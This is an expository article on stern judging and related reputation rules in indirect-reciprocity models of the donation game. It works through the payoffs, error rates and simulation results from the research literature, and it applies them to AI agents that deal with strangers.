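# Stern judging as a reputation rule for AI agents that deal with strangers

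## What is stern judging, and what problem does it solve?

Stern judging is a rule for updating reputations. An agent earns a good reputation by helping someone in good standing or refusing to help someone in bad standing, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite in either case. Economists and evolutionary biologists developed this rule and its alternatives to explain how people who barely know one another cooperate. The same question arises for AI agents, programs that act on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's operator), when they have to deal with other such programs.

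Suppose an agent searches a technical archive for its operator, and a second agent from a different operator asks it to look something up. The first operator pays for the search's computing time, but the answer is worth much more to the second agent than the search costs. The first agent has to decide whether to run the search for an agent it has never met and may never meet again.

### The donation game

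Game theorists simplify this situation to the donation game. One player, the donor, can give another player, the recipient, a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. Suppose c is 1 and b is 5. Each act of help then creates a net gain of 4, so a population whose members all help when their turn comes does far better than one whose members all refuse. In any single game, though, the donor is better off by 1 if it refuses.

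When the same two players meet repeatedly, the recipient can repay help with help and refusal with refusal. This is direct reciprocity, and it needs a second meeting. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a population of 100 players and drew 125 donor-recipient pairs at random in each generation, which gave each player about 2.5 games on average in its life. The chance that any two players would meet twice was negligible, so a donor could not expect the recipient to reward help or punish refusal.

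Cooperation still took over in the run they describe. Each player had a public score, which rose when it helped and fell when it refused, and donors could base their decision to help on the recipient's score. After 166 generations, every player used the same strategy of helping anyone whose score was zero or higher. Helping benefited the helper through indirect reciprocity, in which third parties return the favour based on the helper's reputation, represented here by the score. In 1987 the biologist Richard Alexander traced indirect reciprocity to "direct reciprocity occurring in the presence of interested audiences", as quoted in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019). *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that direct reciprocity relies on what one individual remembers of another, while indirect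 reciprocity relies on what the group remembers.

In most models, a donor follows one of three strategies: always help, always refuse, or discriminate, which means helping recipients in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. Only discriminators look at reputations, so only they give anyone a reason to care about having a good one.

Stern judging is an assessment rule, which determines what label a donor carries after acting. An assessment rule is easy to confuse with a strategy, which determines what the donor does. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, call a strategy an action rule and use "social norm" for the action rule and assessment rule together. Other writers use "social norm" for the assessment rule alone, which causes some confusion. An agent that always refuses can be labelled under stern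 judging without ever changing its conduct. And if a population has no discriminators, even flawless stern judging has no effect, since nobody acts on the labels.

### Four ways to judge a donor

The simplest assessment rules, called first-order rules, depend only on what the donor did. Second-order rules also depend on the recipient's standing, and third-order rules add the donor's standing before the act. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, identify four rules as the most common in this literature. The table gives the donor's new standing under each.

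| Donor's act | Recipient's standing | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

All four rules judge donors good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one. They differ only over bad recipients. A donor can help or refuse a bad recipient, and a rule can judge each act good or bad, so there are four possible combinations, one for each rule. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) therefore writes each rule as a pair of digits. Stern judging is (0,1), which means that a donor scores 0 for helping a bad recipient and 1 for refusing. Anyone who accepts the first two rows of the table and wants a rule that ignores the donor's own past must choose one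 of these four columns, unless the verdict is allowed to depend partly on chance.

Under stern judging, the donor has one good move and one bad move in every encounter, as Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) point out in *Stern-Judging*, the paper that gave the rule its name. The donor's earlier standing doesn't affect the judgment, so a single bad act is enough to lose a good reputation and a single good act restores it.

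The same feature lets an agent in bad standing become good by refusing to help another agent in bad standing. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, remarks on this oddity, which simple standing shares. It follows from the table that a known defector can clear its name at no loss to itself if another known defector happens to ask it for help. Some third-order rules prevent this. Under one that Glynatsi and colleagues list as "Judging", a bad donor stays bad whatever it does to a bad recipient. Observers using such a rule must keep track of the donor's standing before it acted.

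### What goes wrong with image scoring

Image scoring is the obvious rule, but it fails in the last row of the table. For example, X is a known defector, and Y and Z are discriminators in good standing. X asks Y for help and Y refuses, as a discriminator should. Image scoring treats any refusal as bad, so Y gets a bad label. When Y then asks Z for help, Z refuses because of that label and gets a bad label too. Y and Z have both lost their good standing just for refusing to help an agent labeled bad.

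Y could have avoided this by helping X. With c at 1 and b at 5, Y would have lost 1, kept its good label and received 5 from Z, for a total of 4. By refusing, Y got nothing. Image scoring in effect rewards Y for helping the defector. Under stern judging, Y instead gets 5 if it refuses X and loses 1 if it helps, because Z will then refuse to help it. Simple standing gives Y 5 for refusing and 4 for helping. Shunning gives it 0 for refusing and a loss of 1 for helping. These figures follow from the table alone, assuming Y meets Z before it next acts as a donor.

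Simple standing repairs the same fault as stern judging, but it gives Y less reason to refuse X. Under simple standing, Y gains only the saved cost, c, by refusing. Under stern judging, Y gains b + c, because helping X would also lose Y the help from Z, worth b. Indiscriminate helping is a weakness in these models. When Nowak and Sigmund let strategies mutate, populations of discriminators slowly drifted towards helping everybody, since nothing selected against it, and defectors then exploited them. Stern judging penalizes helping a defector, but whether the penalty is large enough to keep a population cooperative depends on conditions that need further analysis.

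Nowak and Sigmund, who invented image scoring, knew of this problem. They say that a discriminator who refuses a low scorer lowers its own score, and Sigmund later called the strategy paradoxical. They kept the simple rule because an onlooker needs to see only the act to apply it. Under a standing rule, the onlooker must also know whom the donor refused and what that recipient deserved, and with incomplete information it will sometimes mistake a justified refusal for an unjustified one. Sigmund also cites Berger (2011), in which a more tolerant first-order rule, based on two of the recipient's past acts instead of one, does sustain cooperation. The three-agent example therefore counts against strict image scoring, but it does not prove that every workable rule has to consider the recipient's standing.

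### Errors, and who holds the record

Agents make mistakes, and the models include two kinds. An execution error, with probability e, occurs when a donor intends to help but fails, as when an AI agent accepts a request and then times out. An assessment error, with probability a, occurs when an observer gives the donor the wrong label, either good instead of bad or bad instead of good. Kawakatsu and colleagues set both probabilities at 0.02 in their main calculations. Pacheco and colleagues used 0.001 and applied execution errors to any intended act, including refusals.

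Even at these low error rates, a faultless discriminator cannot avoid bad labels entirely. Suppose it meets a good recipient and intends to help. It earns a good label if the help goes through and the observer judges correctly, or if the help fails and the observer judges wrongly. The probability is (1 − e)(1 − a) + ea, or about 0.961 when both error rates are 0.02, so roughly one such encounter in 25 leaves a well-meaning agent with a bad label. If the recipient is bad, the donor refuses, and refusal cannot fail the way help can, so under stern judging the donor gets a good label with probability 1 − a, or 0.98. Any usable rule needs a way to recover from an undeserved bad label, which is the practical reason for letting one good act restore a good one.

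The damage a wrong label does also depends on who shares it. Under public assessment, all agents see the same standing for each agent. Few researchers assume that every agent witnesses every act. In the model of Pacheco and colleagues, one third party watches each game, assigns the donor a label, and passes it on to everyone else without further error. If the observer is mistaken, everyone holds the same wrong label. Glynatsi and colleagues also note that, because the population shares one system for updating labels, a deviant can change how it acts but has no control over how others judge it.

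Under private assessment, each agent keeps its own opinion of every other agent. A population of 100 holds 9,900 separate opinions, while public assessment would need 100 labels, one per agent. Kawakatsu and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which members of a group agree with each other but may disagree with other groups.

A rule that considers the recipient's reputation runs into trouble when observers disagree about that reputation. An observer who thinks X is bad will approve of Y's refusal to help X. An observer who missed X's defection and still thinks X is good will disapprove, so the two will disagree about Y as well as X. Image scoring avoids this problem because it ignores X's reputation. Stern judging is very vulnerable to it, and can fail altogether in models with private opinions.

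### Where the rule came from

The idea that a refusal can be justified predates image scoring. The economist Robert Sugden proposed it in 1986, in a game of mutual aid where one randomly chosen player needs help in each round and all the others can contribute. Everybody starts in good standing. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a player loses it by failing to help someone in good standing, but not by failing to help someone who lacks it. Sugden called the strategy T1 and used the same name for a variant of tit for tat. In a passage quoted in FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality*, he explains that the 1 is the number of rounds of cooperation needed to restore lost standing. His rule differs slightly from the "simple standing" in the table. In the classification that Glynatsi and colleagues use, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient stays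 bad under standing but becomes good under simple standing.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, used the theory of repeated games to study when self-interested agents who keep changing partners can hold one another to an agreement. In his models, a defection against one agent brings sanctions from others. He gives an example where this works without public reputations, with each agent knowing only its own experience. His more general result does rely on reputations. If every agent carries a label and the community updates the labels systematically, it can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Pacheco and colleagues observe that Kandori's rule, simplified to a fixed form, is the one they call stern judging.

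Biologists had written about indirect reciprocity since the 1970s, but according to Gaudeul and colleagues, most of their later research follows in the tradition of Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 paper on image scoring. Nowak and Sigmund knew Sugden's rule and thought it a good approximation to how human communities behave, but they built their model on image scores. Stern judging got its name in 2006, after Pacheco and colleagues saw it prevail in simulations of competing tribes. The word "stern" refers to its prompt punishment of a bad act, though they gave equal weight to its prompt forgiveness.

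They also thought that the rule suited online trade, where strangers make one-off deals based on a rating. This is the closest older parallel to the AI agent with its archive. However, Sigmund points out that eBay's ratings record whether customers were satisfied and ignore the customers' own reputations. The ratings are therefore first-order, closer to image scoring than to stern judging. The high level of honesty on eBay is decent evidence that a crude public record can support dealings between strangers, but we can learn very little from it about whether a sterner one would do better.

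## How does the rule sustain cooperation when everyone shares one record?

If all agents see the same labels, simple algebra shows whether stern judging can keep a large population made up entirely of discriminators cooperative. For cooperation to last, most agents must be in good standing, because discriminators refuse to help anyone who isn't. An agent that switches to refusing everyone or helping everyone must also earn less than the discriminators, because agents in these models copy whoever earns more.

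### How many agents keep a good name

With execution errors e and assessment errors a, a discriminator that meets a good recipient gets a good label with probability ε = (1 − e)(1 − a) + ea. Under stern judging, one that meets a bad recipient gets a good label with probability 1 − a. Let g be the share of agents in good standing. Once the labels have settled, g stays the same from one round to the next, so

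g = gε + (1 − g)(1 − a).

Solving for g gives (1 − a)/(2 − ε − a). With both error rates at 0.01, ε is 0.9802 and g is 0.98. About 97% of encounters then end in help. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, arrive at the same equation. (Their worked example, with error rates of 0.02, puts g at roughly 0.93, but their formula gives 0.96.)

Image scoring changes only the last term. A discriminator that refuses a bad recipient now gets a good label only if the observer makes a mistake, so g = gε + (1 − g)a, and g drops to 0.34. Two agents in three carry a bad label even though all of them follow the same cooperative strategy. Reducing the error rates to 0.001 still leaves g at about a third under image scoring, compared with 0.998 under stern judging. Errors create the first bad labels, but nearly all the later ones come from discriminators refusing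 agents that already have a bad label.

Simple standing gives the same g as stern judging, and shunning gives the same g as image scoring. Discriminators never help a bad recipient, so in this population only the verdict on refusing bad recipients affects g when the recipient is bad.

### Can a defector do better?

Under stern judging, an agent that refuses everybody earns far less than the discriminators around it, which help only recipients in good standing. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) gives the payoffs when every agent meets every other once as donor and once as recipient. If g is the share of agents in good standing, b the benefit of help, c its cost and e the chance that intended help fails, a discriminator receives (1 − e)bg from each partner on average and loses (1 − e)cg by helping. The defector loses nothing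 and receives (1 − e)b multiplied by the share of the time it is in good standing. That share is ga + (1 − g)(1 − a), where a is the chance of a wrong label, because the defector is labelled good by mistake when it refuses a good recipient and correctly when it refuses a bad one. At 1% errors, the share is about 3%. With b at 5 and c at 1, the discriminator earns 3.88 per partner and the defector 0.14.

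The discriminator's payoff minus the defector's is (1 − e)g[b(ε − a) − c], so discriminators earn more than a rare defector whenever b(ε − a) > c. At 1% errors, b/c must be above 1.03, so the benefit of help only has to exceed its cost by about 3%.

The same subtraction gives the same condition for all four assessment rules. The margin is smaller under image scoring and shunning, because g is smaller, but its sign doesn't change. If we test only against defectors, image scoring looks less productive than stern judging but just as safe.

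All this assumes that defectors are rare. If discriminators make up a share f of the population, the bracket becomes bf(ε − a) − c, and they increase relative to defectors only when f is above c/[b(ε − a)]. This threshold is 21% when b/c is 5, and 52% when b/c is 2. Kessinger and colleagues give the same threshold and note that a few discriminators can never invade a population of defectors, so stern judging cannot start cooperation in this model.

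### Why indiscriminate helpers are the harder problem

One agent might instead start helping everyone, like an archive agent that answers every request without checking who sent it. The table compares a discriminator's payoff with that of a single defector and a single unconditional helper. The figures follow from the payoffs above, with b at 5, c at 1 and both error rates at 0.01. They include a common factor of (1 − e) that the formulas in the fourth column omit.

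| Assessment rule | Share in good standing | Advantage over a defector | Advantage over a helper, as a formula | Advantage over a helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.98 | 3.74 | (1 − g)[c + b(ε − a)] | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.98 | 3.74 | (1 − g)c | 0.02 |
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 1.28 | (1 − g)[c − b(ε − a)] | −2.53 |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 1.28 | (1 − g)c | 0.66 |

The helper acts differently from a discriminator only when it meets a bad recipient, which happens with probability 1 − g. Helping that recipient lowers the helper's payoff by c under every rule, but it usually also ruins the helper's good reputation under stern judging, while it protects that reputation under image scoring. The formulas are the same as in the earlier example with X, Y and Z, except that b is reduced to b(ε − a) to allow for errors.

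For image scoring, the bracket is negative exactly when b(ε − a) > c, which is also the condition for keeping defectors out. Discriminators under image scoring therefore lose to either defectors or unconditional cooperators, whatever the ratio of b to c. Shunning keeps both out, but it leaves about two in three agents with a bad reputation, so about two in three encounters end in refusal.

Helpers harm nobody directly, but defectors can exploit them, as they did in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. The advantage of discriminators over defectors depends on the discriminators' share of the population, whoever makes up the rest. Defectors start to do better than discriminators once helpers exceed about 79% of the population with b/c at 5, or 48% with b/c at 2. Under a rule that lets helpers multiply, cooperation can therefore be lost in two steps, as helpers displace discriminators and defectors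 then exploit the helpers, without discriminators ever losing to defectors directly.

Stern judging counters the first step, but only slightly when things are going well. An advantage of 0.11 on an income of 3.88 is about 3%, compared with half a percent under simple standing. Chance could easily outweigh either advantage in a small population. Both shrink towards zero as errors become rare, because there are then hardly any bad recipients to help, but they grow when defectors appear. If a tenth of the population defects and the rest discriminate, a lone helper falls behind by 0.56 under stern judging and by 0.10 under simple standing.

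### Sixty-four tribes

These calculations take the assessment rule as given. Pacheco and colleagues let the rules compete, in simulations of 64 tribes with 64 agents each. Every tribe had a single assessment rule, which could depend on the donor's act, the donor's standing and the recipient's standing. That makes eight possible situations with a good or bad verdict for each, and so 256 possible rules. A donor's strategy could depend on its own standing and the recipient's, which makes four situations in which to help or refuse, and so 16 possible strategies.

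In each generation, every agent played once with every other member of its tribe. The next generation copied strategies from within the tribe in proportion to their payoffs, with occasional mutations. Tribes sometimes came into conflict, and those with higher average payoffs tended to win. The losing tribe's rule then moved towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few members of the winning tribe replaced members of the losing one. Selection thus favoured strategies that earned high payoffs within a tribe and rules that raised the whole tribe's average payoff.

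Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of b, each for 9,000 generations before collecting data from another 1,000. For each of the eight verdicts, they checked whether more than half of the runs had settled on good or on bad. The results matched stern judging, which ignores the donor's own standing, although the rules could have taken it into account. Different kinds of conflict, from a plain comparison of payoffs to a war of attrition, changed how fast the tribes converged but not which rule they converged on. In separate simulations that held the rule fixed, stern judging outperformed standing, simple standing and image scoring over a wide range of benefits.

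The simulation results are good evidence that stern judging does well in a world like the simulated one. One small reservation is that each verdict was tallied separately, so it doesn't strictly follow that most runs ended with the complete stern judging rule.

Two assumptions about the tribes matter more. The first is that all members of a tribe judged by the same rule. Pacheco and colleagues left open how members came to share it, beyond suggesting some kind of education, and they point out that their way of spreading reputations would not be valid if members used different rules, since agents have to trust one another's judgements. The second is that every label reached everyone intact, so no agent missed a label, received a garbled one or had reason to doubt its source.

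Using a single observer also matters, mostly for the rules that sustained less cooperation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues replaced the observer with a small panel, whose members each judge a different, randomly chosen act by the same agent. If the panel publishes a good label whenever at least one member approves, image scoring and shunning can sustain as much cooperation as stern judging, and two members are usually enough. By their equations, a panel of two would put more than 99.9% of discriminators in good standing under image scoring at 1% errors, compared with 34% for one observer. Stern judging does best with a strict panel, which calls an agent good only if all members approve. Image scoring therefore does poorly partly because the record is built from one judgement at a time.

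### Competition without wars

Kessinger and colleagues found a similar result with a gentler form of competition. They divided a population of discriminators into two groups, each with its own shared record and assessment rule, and let agents move to whichever group gave higher payoffs. Usually one group absorbed the other. When both used the same rule, the larger group won because its members shared their opinions with more of the population. But a group using stern judging could take over even when it started as the minority, against any of the other three rules except shunning when b was only about twice c. In that case, the growth of the shunning group made the population vulnerable to defectors.

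For example, in their comparison of stern judging with simple standing, with two groups of equal size and error rates of 2%, each group approved of about 96% of its own members. The simple-standing group also approved of 83% of the stern judgers, but the stern judgers approved of only 75% of the simple-standing group. Stern judgers therefore received more help from the other group than they gave it.

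That explains why agents would switch to the stern group, but is a weak reason to prefer the rule for the population as a whole, because part of the rule's success came from the generosity of a more tolerant neighbouring group.

### The leading eight

In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa studied this question with an exhaustive search. The 256 assessment rules and 16 strategies of the tribal simulations give 4,096 combinations. According to *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), only eight of these both sustain high levels of cooperation and are evolutionarily stable in the donation game. A combination is evolutionarily stable if a rare agent with a different strategy earns less than everyone else.

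*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) summarises what the eight rules have in common. Good agents help one another and stay good. A donor that refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor can refuse a bad recipient and stay good, and a bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. These principles fix five of the eight verdicts. Each of the other three can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

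| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

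Image scoring and shunning are not among the "leading eight" rules because both give a bad label to a good donor that refuses to help a bad recipient. Stern judging and simple standing are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's reputation.

When errors are very rare, all eight rules are stable as long as b is greater than c. Murase and Hilbe also describe a "secondary sixteen", which are stable only if b is more than twice c. Under these rules, a bad agent can regain its good name even by refusing to help a good recipient. The sooner an agent can regain its good name, the less it loses from a bad label, so b must be larger relative to c to keep cooperation stable.

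All eight rules are stable, so stability is no reason to choose stern judging over the other seven. The case for it depends on what happens when rules or strategies compete. The list also applies only to the donation game. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* notes that few researchers have studied indirect reciprocity in other social dilemmas.

### Would a more complex rule do better?

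*Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2018) tested whether stern judging does well because it has lacked more complex rules to compete with. The paper added the recipient's previous standing to the information a rule can use, so a rule could treat a recipient that had been bad for some time differently from one that had only just become bad. This allowed 65,536 assessment rules, and agents could choose among 256 strategies. In simulated populations of 50, with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, only about 0.2% of the rules led to help in more than 90% of encounters.

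Santos and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by the number of terms in the shortest logical formula that states when a donor earns a good label. Image scoring needs one term (the donor helped). Simple standing needs two (the donor helped, or the recipient was bad), and stern judging needs four (the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad). The most complex rules need 32. None of the rules with more than four terms produced more cooperation than stern judging.

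Simple standing did much worse once agents could use the more elaborate strategies. Santos and colleagues trace this to a pattern in the successful rules. Under those rules, a good donor that meets a recipient with a lasting bad reputation keeps its own good reputation if it refuses to help and loses it if it helps. Of the leading eight, only consistent standing, L5, stern judging and judging fit this pattern, and they are the four with "Bad" in the first column of the table. The same penalty for helping bad recipients keeps unconditional helpers from spreading in the algebra above, and it also appears in this search across tens of thousands of rules.

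These results strengthen the 2006 finding because stern judging performed well against far more complex rules. But they don't test its main assumption, because one bystander again assigned a public label under a rule that everyone shared. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) found that the leading rules depend on the size of the community, although the 2018 paper describes stern judging as successful in both small and large populations.

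### When every agent brings its own rule

*Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) reports the least favourable result for stern judging. Each agent had its own assessment rule and strategy, and agents copied both from others who earned more. Murase and Hilbe compared 2,080 combinations of rule and strategy in populations of 50. When any agent could meet any other, cooperation stayed below 20%, and it was close to zero when rules could not consider the donor's own standing.

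Cooperation flourished when the population was divided into many groups, with agents playing only inside their own group and occasionally copying strategies from others. Standing was then the most successful rule, and stern judging did badly. A good donor that helps a bad recipient keeps its good reputation under standing but loses it under stern judging.

This result doesn't contradict the 2006 one, because the agents in these simulations held private opinions, and stern judging tends to break down when opinions are private. Murase and Hilbe attribute the success of stern judging in other work, including that of Kessinger and colleagues, to perfectly synchronised opinions. But their simulations show how much the 2006 result depended on giving each tribe one rule and one record from the start.

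They also show that a rule can be stable once everyone uses it and still be unlikely to take hold. Simple standing seldom displaces defectors, because a bad defector that refuses to help another earns a good label. Stern judging also labels that defector good. With a shared record, its equation for a population of only defectors puts half of them in good standing at any time, whatever the rate of assessment errors. A lone discriminator would try to help half the agents it met, on average, and get no help back. Under the four rules in the table that keep a bad donor bad for refusing a bad recipient, about 9% of defectors are in good standing when the error rate is 1%.

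The strategies that did displace defectors often gave way to unconditional helpers, either by chance or through a series of intermediate strategies, and defectors then replaced the helpers. This two-step collapse, described earlier, was a main reason cooperation was so rare.

Agents that learn may start cooperating more easily than agents that copy one another. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that begin by refusing everyone can learn the cooperative strategy for each of the leading eight, provided the assessment rule is already in place. If they can always see one another's standing, cooperation is stable when their discount factor per round exceeds c/b. With b/c at 5, the factor must exceed 0.2, so the agents can be quite short-sighted.

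### The exact conditions for stability

Most early results on stability assumed that errors were vanishingly rare. Glynatsi and colleagues removed that assumption in 2025 and derived exact conditions for any error rate, still with a shared record. They calculate how much more an agent will earn in the long run with a good label than with a bad one. Helping is the best choice when this amount, multiplied by how much helping raises the chance of a good label, exceeds c.

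Under stern judging, in a population of discriminators, the long-run value of a good label is exactly b. A label lasts only until the agent next acts as donor, and on average the agent is a recipient once before then. The resulting condition is

b/c > 1/[(1 − e)(1 − 2a)(1 − m)],

where m is the chance that an observer mistakes a refusal for help. If m is zero, this is the same threshold as before, 1.03 at 1% errors. Glynatsi and colleagues include m partly because defectors have a reason to misrepresent what they did. If half of all refusals passed for help, b/c would have to exceed 2.06.

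Simple standing has exactly the same threshold, so stern judging's success in evolutionary simulations can't come from being stable under a wider range of conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that it comes from a larger penalty for switching strategies. They compared the agents' usual strategy with all 15 alternatives and found that switching lowered an agent's payoff more, on average, under stern judging than under simple standing. The earlier table shows this for unconditional helpers.

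Staying tolerates errors better than stern judging and the rest of the leading eight. Under staying, a bad donor that meets a bad recipient remains bad whatever it does. Bad labels therefore last longer, which makes a good label worth more. At 1% errors the difference is negligible, as the formulas give a minimum b/c of about 1.01 for staying and 1.03 for stern judging. With execution and assessment errors both at 10%, and no refusals mistaken for help, the minimums are 1.17 and 1.39. The 2006 simulations used error rates of 0.1%, so stern judging's weakness would hardly have shown.

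## What happens when agents hold different opinions of one another?

Stern judging can tolerate a fair number of mistakes when agents share one record of reputations. But if each agent keeps its own opinions and never compares them with anyone else's, even a tiny error rate makes the rule fail, because eventually half of all opinions are good and half are bad, however well or badly anyone behaves. Most of the known remedies work by bringing agents' opinions back into agreement.

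### How one mistake spreads

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the problem with three agents, X, Y and Z, that start out thinking well of one another. Y helps X, but Z misjudges the act and now thinks Y is bad. When Y asks Z for help, Z refuses, as a discriminator should. X still thinks Y is good, so X considers the refusal unjustified and labels Z bad.

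Z's mistake also affects agents that had no part in it. If a fourth agent, W, helps Y, most observers approve, but Z thinks W has helped a bad agent and labels W bad. A wrong opinion therefore does damage both when its holder acts as a donor and when it judges other donors.

The same mistake in a shared record would do little harm, because everyone would approve of the refusals and Y could soon recover its good label.

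Private disagreements can also divide a population into lasting camps. Suppose there are two camps, and each thinks its own members are good and the other's are bad. When an agent helps a member of its own camp, its camp approves, but the other camp disapproves because it sees help for a bad agent. When an agent refuses to help a member of the other camp, its own camp again approves and the other disapproves. As long as agents act on their own opinions and make no further mistakes, those opinions never change.

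### Why standing settles at one half

Suppose first that nobody makes mistakes and everyone is a discriminator. Each donor then helps recipients it considers good and refuses those it considers bad, so under stern judging an observer approves of the donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient.

Let g now be the share of all opinions that are good. If opinions are independent, donor and observer both think well of the recipient with probability g² and both think badly of it with probability (1 − g)². Once opinions have settled,

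g = g² + (1 − g)².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/2. A population can stay at 1 only if there are no bad opinions. If a small share x of opinions is bad, that share almost doubles, to 2x(1 − x), after everyone has updated every opinion once. Starting from 1%, bad opinions rise to 2%, 4%, 7% and 14% in the first four rounds, and to just under 50% after eight.

Errors complicate the equation without changing the result. With execution errors e, assessment errors a and ε defined as before, there are four cases.

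| Donor's opinion of the recipient | Observer's opinion of the recipient | Probability | Chance that the donor gets a good label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | g² | ε |
| Good | Bad | g(1 − g) | 1 − ε |
| Bad | Good | g(1 − g) | a |
| Bad | Bad | (1 − g)² | 1 − a |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the new g. If g is 1/2, each row has probability 1/4 and the chances in the last column add up to 2, so the new g is again 1/2, whatever the error rates. The other solution is now greater than 1, which is impossible for a share. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) prove in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* that opinions in this model always converge to a single equilibrium, so starting with good opinions doesn't help.

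An unconditional helper gets a good label with probability gε + (1 − g)(1 − ε), and a defector with probability ga + (1 − g)(1 − a). When g is 1/2, both probabilities are 1/2, so everyone receives the same amount of help and agents differ only in how much they give. With b at 5, c at 1 and 1% errors, a defector among discriminators earns 2.48 per partner, a discriminator 1.98 and a helper 1.49. Agents that copy whoever earns more will all become defectors. No ratio of b to c is high enough to prevent this, because helping others no longer brings an agent more help in return.

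Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove more generally that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. The observer may be the donor's next partner, so the donor would benefit from knowing what the observer thinks of the recipient. The donor's own opinion gives it no information about this, so it gains nothing in reputation by treating recipients it likes differently from those it dislikes. Either helping everyone or refusing everyone always gives the donor at least as high a payoff.

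### Watching the same acts is not enough

Opinions are independent if each agent judges a different sample of acts. Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, showed that the problem remains even if everyone watches the same acts. In their model, a fraction q of a very large population observes each act, and each observer makes its own mistakes. They derived g = 1/2 whenever q is below 1 or observers make any errors.

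In another simulation, 100 agents all started with good opinions of one another. Each agent saw 99% of the acts and misjudged 1% of those it saw. After 50 acts, nearly everyone still agreed about each agent. After 5,000 acts, or about 50 per agent, the opinions looked random.

Suppose two observers watch every act, and let d be the share of agents they disagree about. Under stern judging, if they disagree about a recipient, they will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does, and if they agree about the recipient, they will agree about the donor. The exception in both cases is when exactly one of them makes a mistake. If m is the chance of that, d settles where d = d(1 − m) + (1 − d)m, which gives d = 1/2 for any m above zero. Fewer errors only slow the process. With 1% errors, the two observers disagree about a quarter of the agents after about 17 acts per agent, and with 0.1%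 errors it takes about ten times as long.

Two observers who disagree about an agent will agree about it again as soon as they both correctly judge its behaviour towards a recipient they agree on. Uchida and Sasaki's explanation is therefore slightly too strong when it says that the two will go on disagreeing whatever the agent does and whoever it meets. Disagreements persist because those about recipients create new ones about donors as fast as old ones disappear.

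### Which rules survive better

The other rules do not all pass disagreements on in this way. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient. Under simple standing, both approve of the donor if it helps, and they disagree about it only if it refuses, which is rare when most opinions are good. Under shunning, they disagree about the donor if it helps and both disapprove if it refuses. Private opinions make no difference to image scoring, whose g was already low.

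Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, compared all the leading eight rules. For each rule, they simulated 30 agents using it, 30 unconditional helpers and 30 defectors over two million rounds. Each agent saw a given act with probability 0.9 and misperceived it with probability 0.05. In a second set of simulations, 50 agents could switch between using the rule, helping everyone and refusing everyone, with b/c at 5. The table shows how often agents using each rule saw each type as good, and how often the rule prevailed in the second set. The second column repeats a verdict from the earlier table of the leading eight.

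| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Opinion of one another | Opinion of helpers | Opinion of defectors | How often the rule prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Good | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent standing | Bad | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple standing | Good | 90% | 96% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | 87% | 95% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | 65% | 70% | 42% | 0.5% |
| Stern judging | Bad | 50% | 51% | 50% | 0% |
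| Staying | Good | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging | Bad | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern judgers could not tell defectors from fellow stern judgers, as the algebra predicts. Whether a rule lets a good donor help a bad recipient (the second column) explains much of the rest. The four rules that allow such help kept their users' opinions of one another above 85%, while the other four did far worse. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* similarly found that all the stable cooperative rules approve of such help. Condemning it protected cooperation from unconditional helpers when everyone shared a record, but when records are private it makes agents condemn one another over honest differences of opinion.

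A high opinion of one another was not enough for a rule's users to prevail. Simple standing and L4 were too lenient toward defectors, who can gain a good label by refusing to help each other. Consistent standing prevailed most often, but even a population of only its users cooperated less than 70% of the time once errors exceeded 5%. The 50% for judging does not indicate success, because its users thought everyone was bad and never helped.

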